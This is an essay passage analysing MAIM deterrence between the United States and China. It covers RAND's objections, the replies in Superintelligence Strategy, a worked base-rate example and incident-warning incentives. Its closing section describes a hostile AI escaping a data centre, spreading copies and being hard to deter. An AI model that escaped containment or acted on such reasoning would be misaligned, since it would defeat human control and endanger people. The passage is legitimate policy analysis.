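In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr summarises objections that he and two RAND colleagues raised earlier. They argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. A state that reached superintelligence before its rivals acted might also block their attack. Constant suspicion could produce what the RAND group calls a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

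An invented example shows how serious the intelligence problem is. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is close to superintelligence. Spies see a certain warning sign 80% of the time if it is close and 10% of the time if it is not. When they do see the sign, the chance that the rival really is close is:

(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%

An attack would then hit a harmless project about 70% of the time.

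*Superintelligence Strategy* replies to several of these objections. A covert cyberattack or an insider could disrupt a single project, so sabotage need not involve missiles or hundreds of targets. A state could not easily protect that project by burying it, because an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build and rivals could interfere during construction. Inspections would address the intelligence problem. If they cut false signs from 10% to 1% in the example above, a sign would be right about 81% of the time. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also argue that the main alternatives are worse, because states would cheat on a voluntary halt that nobody could verify, and an open race for dominance would provoke an attack anyway.

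The reply about cyberattacks is persuasive for the lower steps of the ladder. States already spy on and sabotage each other without going to war, as the Stuxnet attack on Iran showed. But covert sabotage usually only delays a project, so a state has to keep attacking it. Sabotage will also become harder as developers get better at protecting their models against foreign spies. Security that helps contain a hostile AI would therefore weaken this kind of deterrence.

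The objection about thresholds is harder to answer. Even METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether Anthropic's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold, and foreign spies would usually know much less than either. Training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, so a government could mistake a software fault for sabotage and retaliate against an innocent rival.

Mazarr also objects to comparing MAIM with nuclear deterrence, which worked because each side could retaliate after being hit, so neither gained by striking first. MAIM relies on striking first. He proposes instead that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, improve their intelligence gathering, keep investing so that neither falls far behind, and make their societies more resilient. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one country could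 take over. If he is wrong about that, a promise not to attack may not last.

Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure to protect it from attack, but in an emergency this would make it harder for responders to find the data centres where a hostile AI might be running.

Threats of sabotage could also discourage states from warning each other. Under MAIM, a state that admits it has lost control of an AI gives its rivals a reason to attack its data centres, so it may stay silent in the hours when a warning would help most. The incident channel would be more useful if states promised not to treat such a warning as grounds for an attack. The promise need not protect a state that then refused to stop the project.

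### Why an AI is harder to deter than a state

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a threat against the people who decide to build a dangerous system. It might stop them from creating a hostile AI, but it does little once the AI has escaped. If the AI were still confined to one data centre, a foreign attack there might stop it. If it had spread, the attack would mainly hurt the country whose engineers understood the AI best.

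Rivals can deter a state because it has a population, territory and leaders who want to survive. They know whom to threaten and roughly what the state would hate to lose. *Superintelligence Strategy* acknowledges that MAIM depends on rational actors, so it recommends keeping powerful AI away from terrorists instead of trying to deter them. A hostile AI might have no territory to protect and might not mind losing a copy if others survived. Officials who did not know its goals would not know which threats could deter it.

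Deterrence also requires promising the other side that it will be safe if it holds back. Governments can make that promise to each other because they expect to keep coexisting. They would struggle to make it to a hostile AI because they would want to remove it however well it behaved, and an AI that understood this would have little to gain by holding back.
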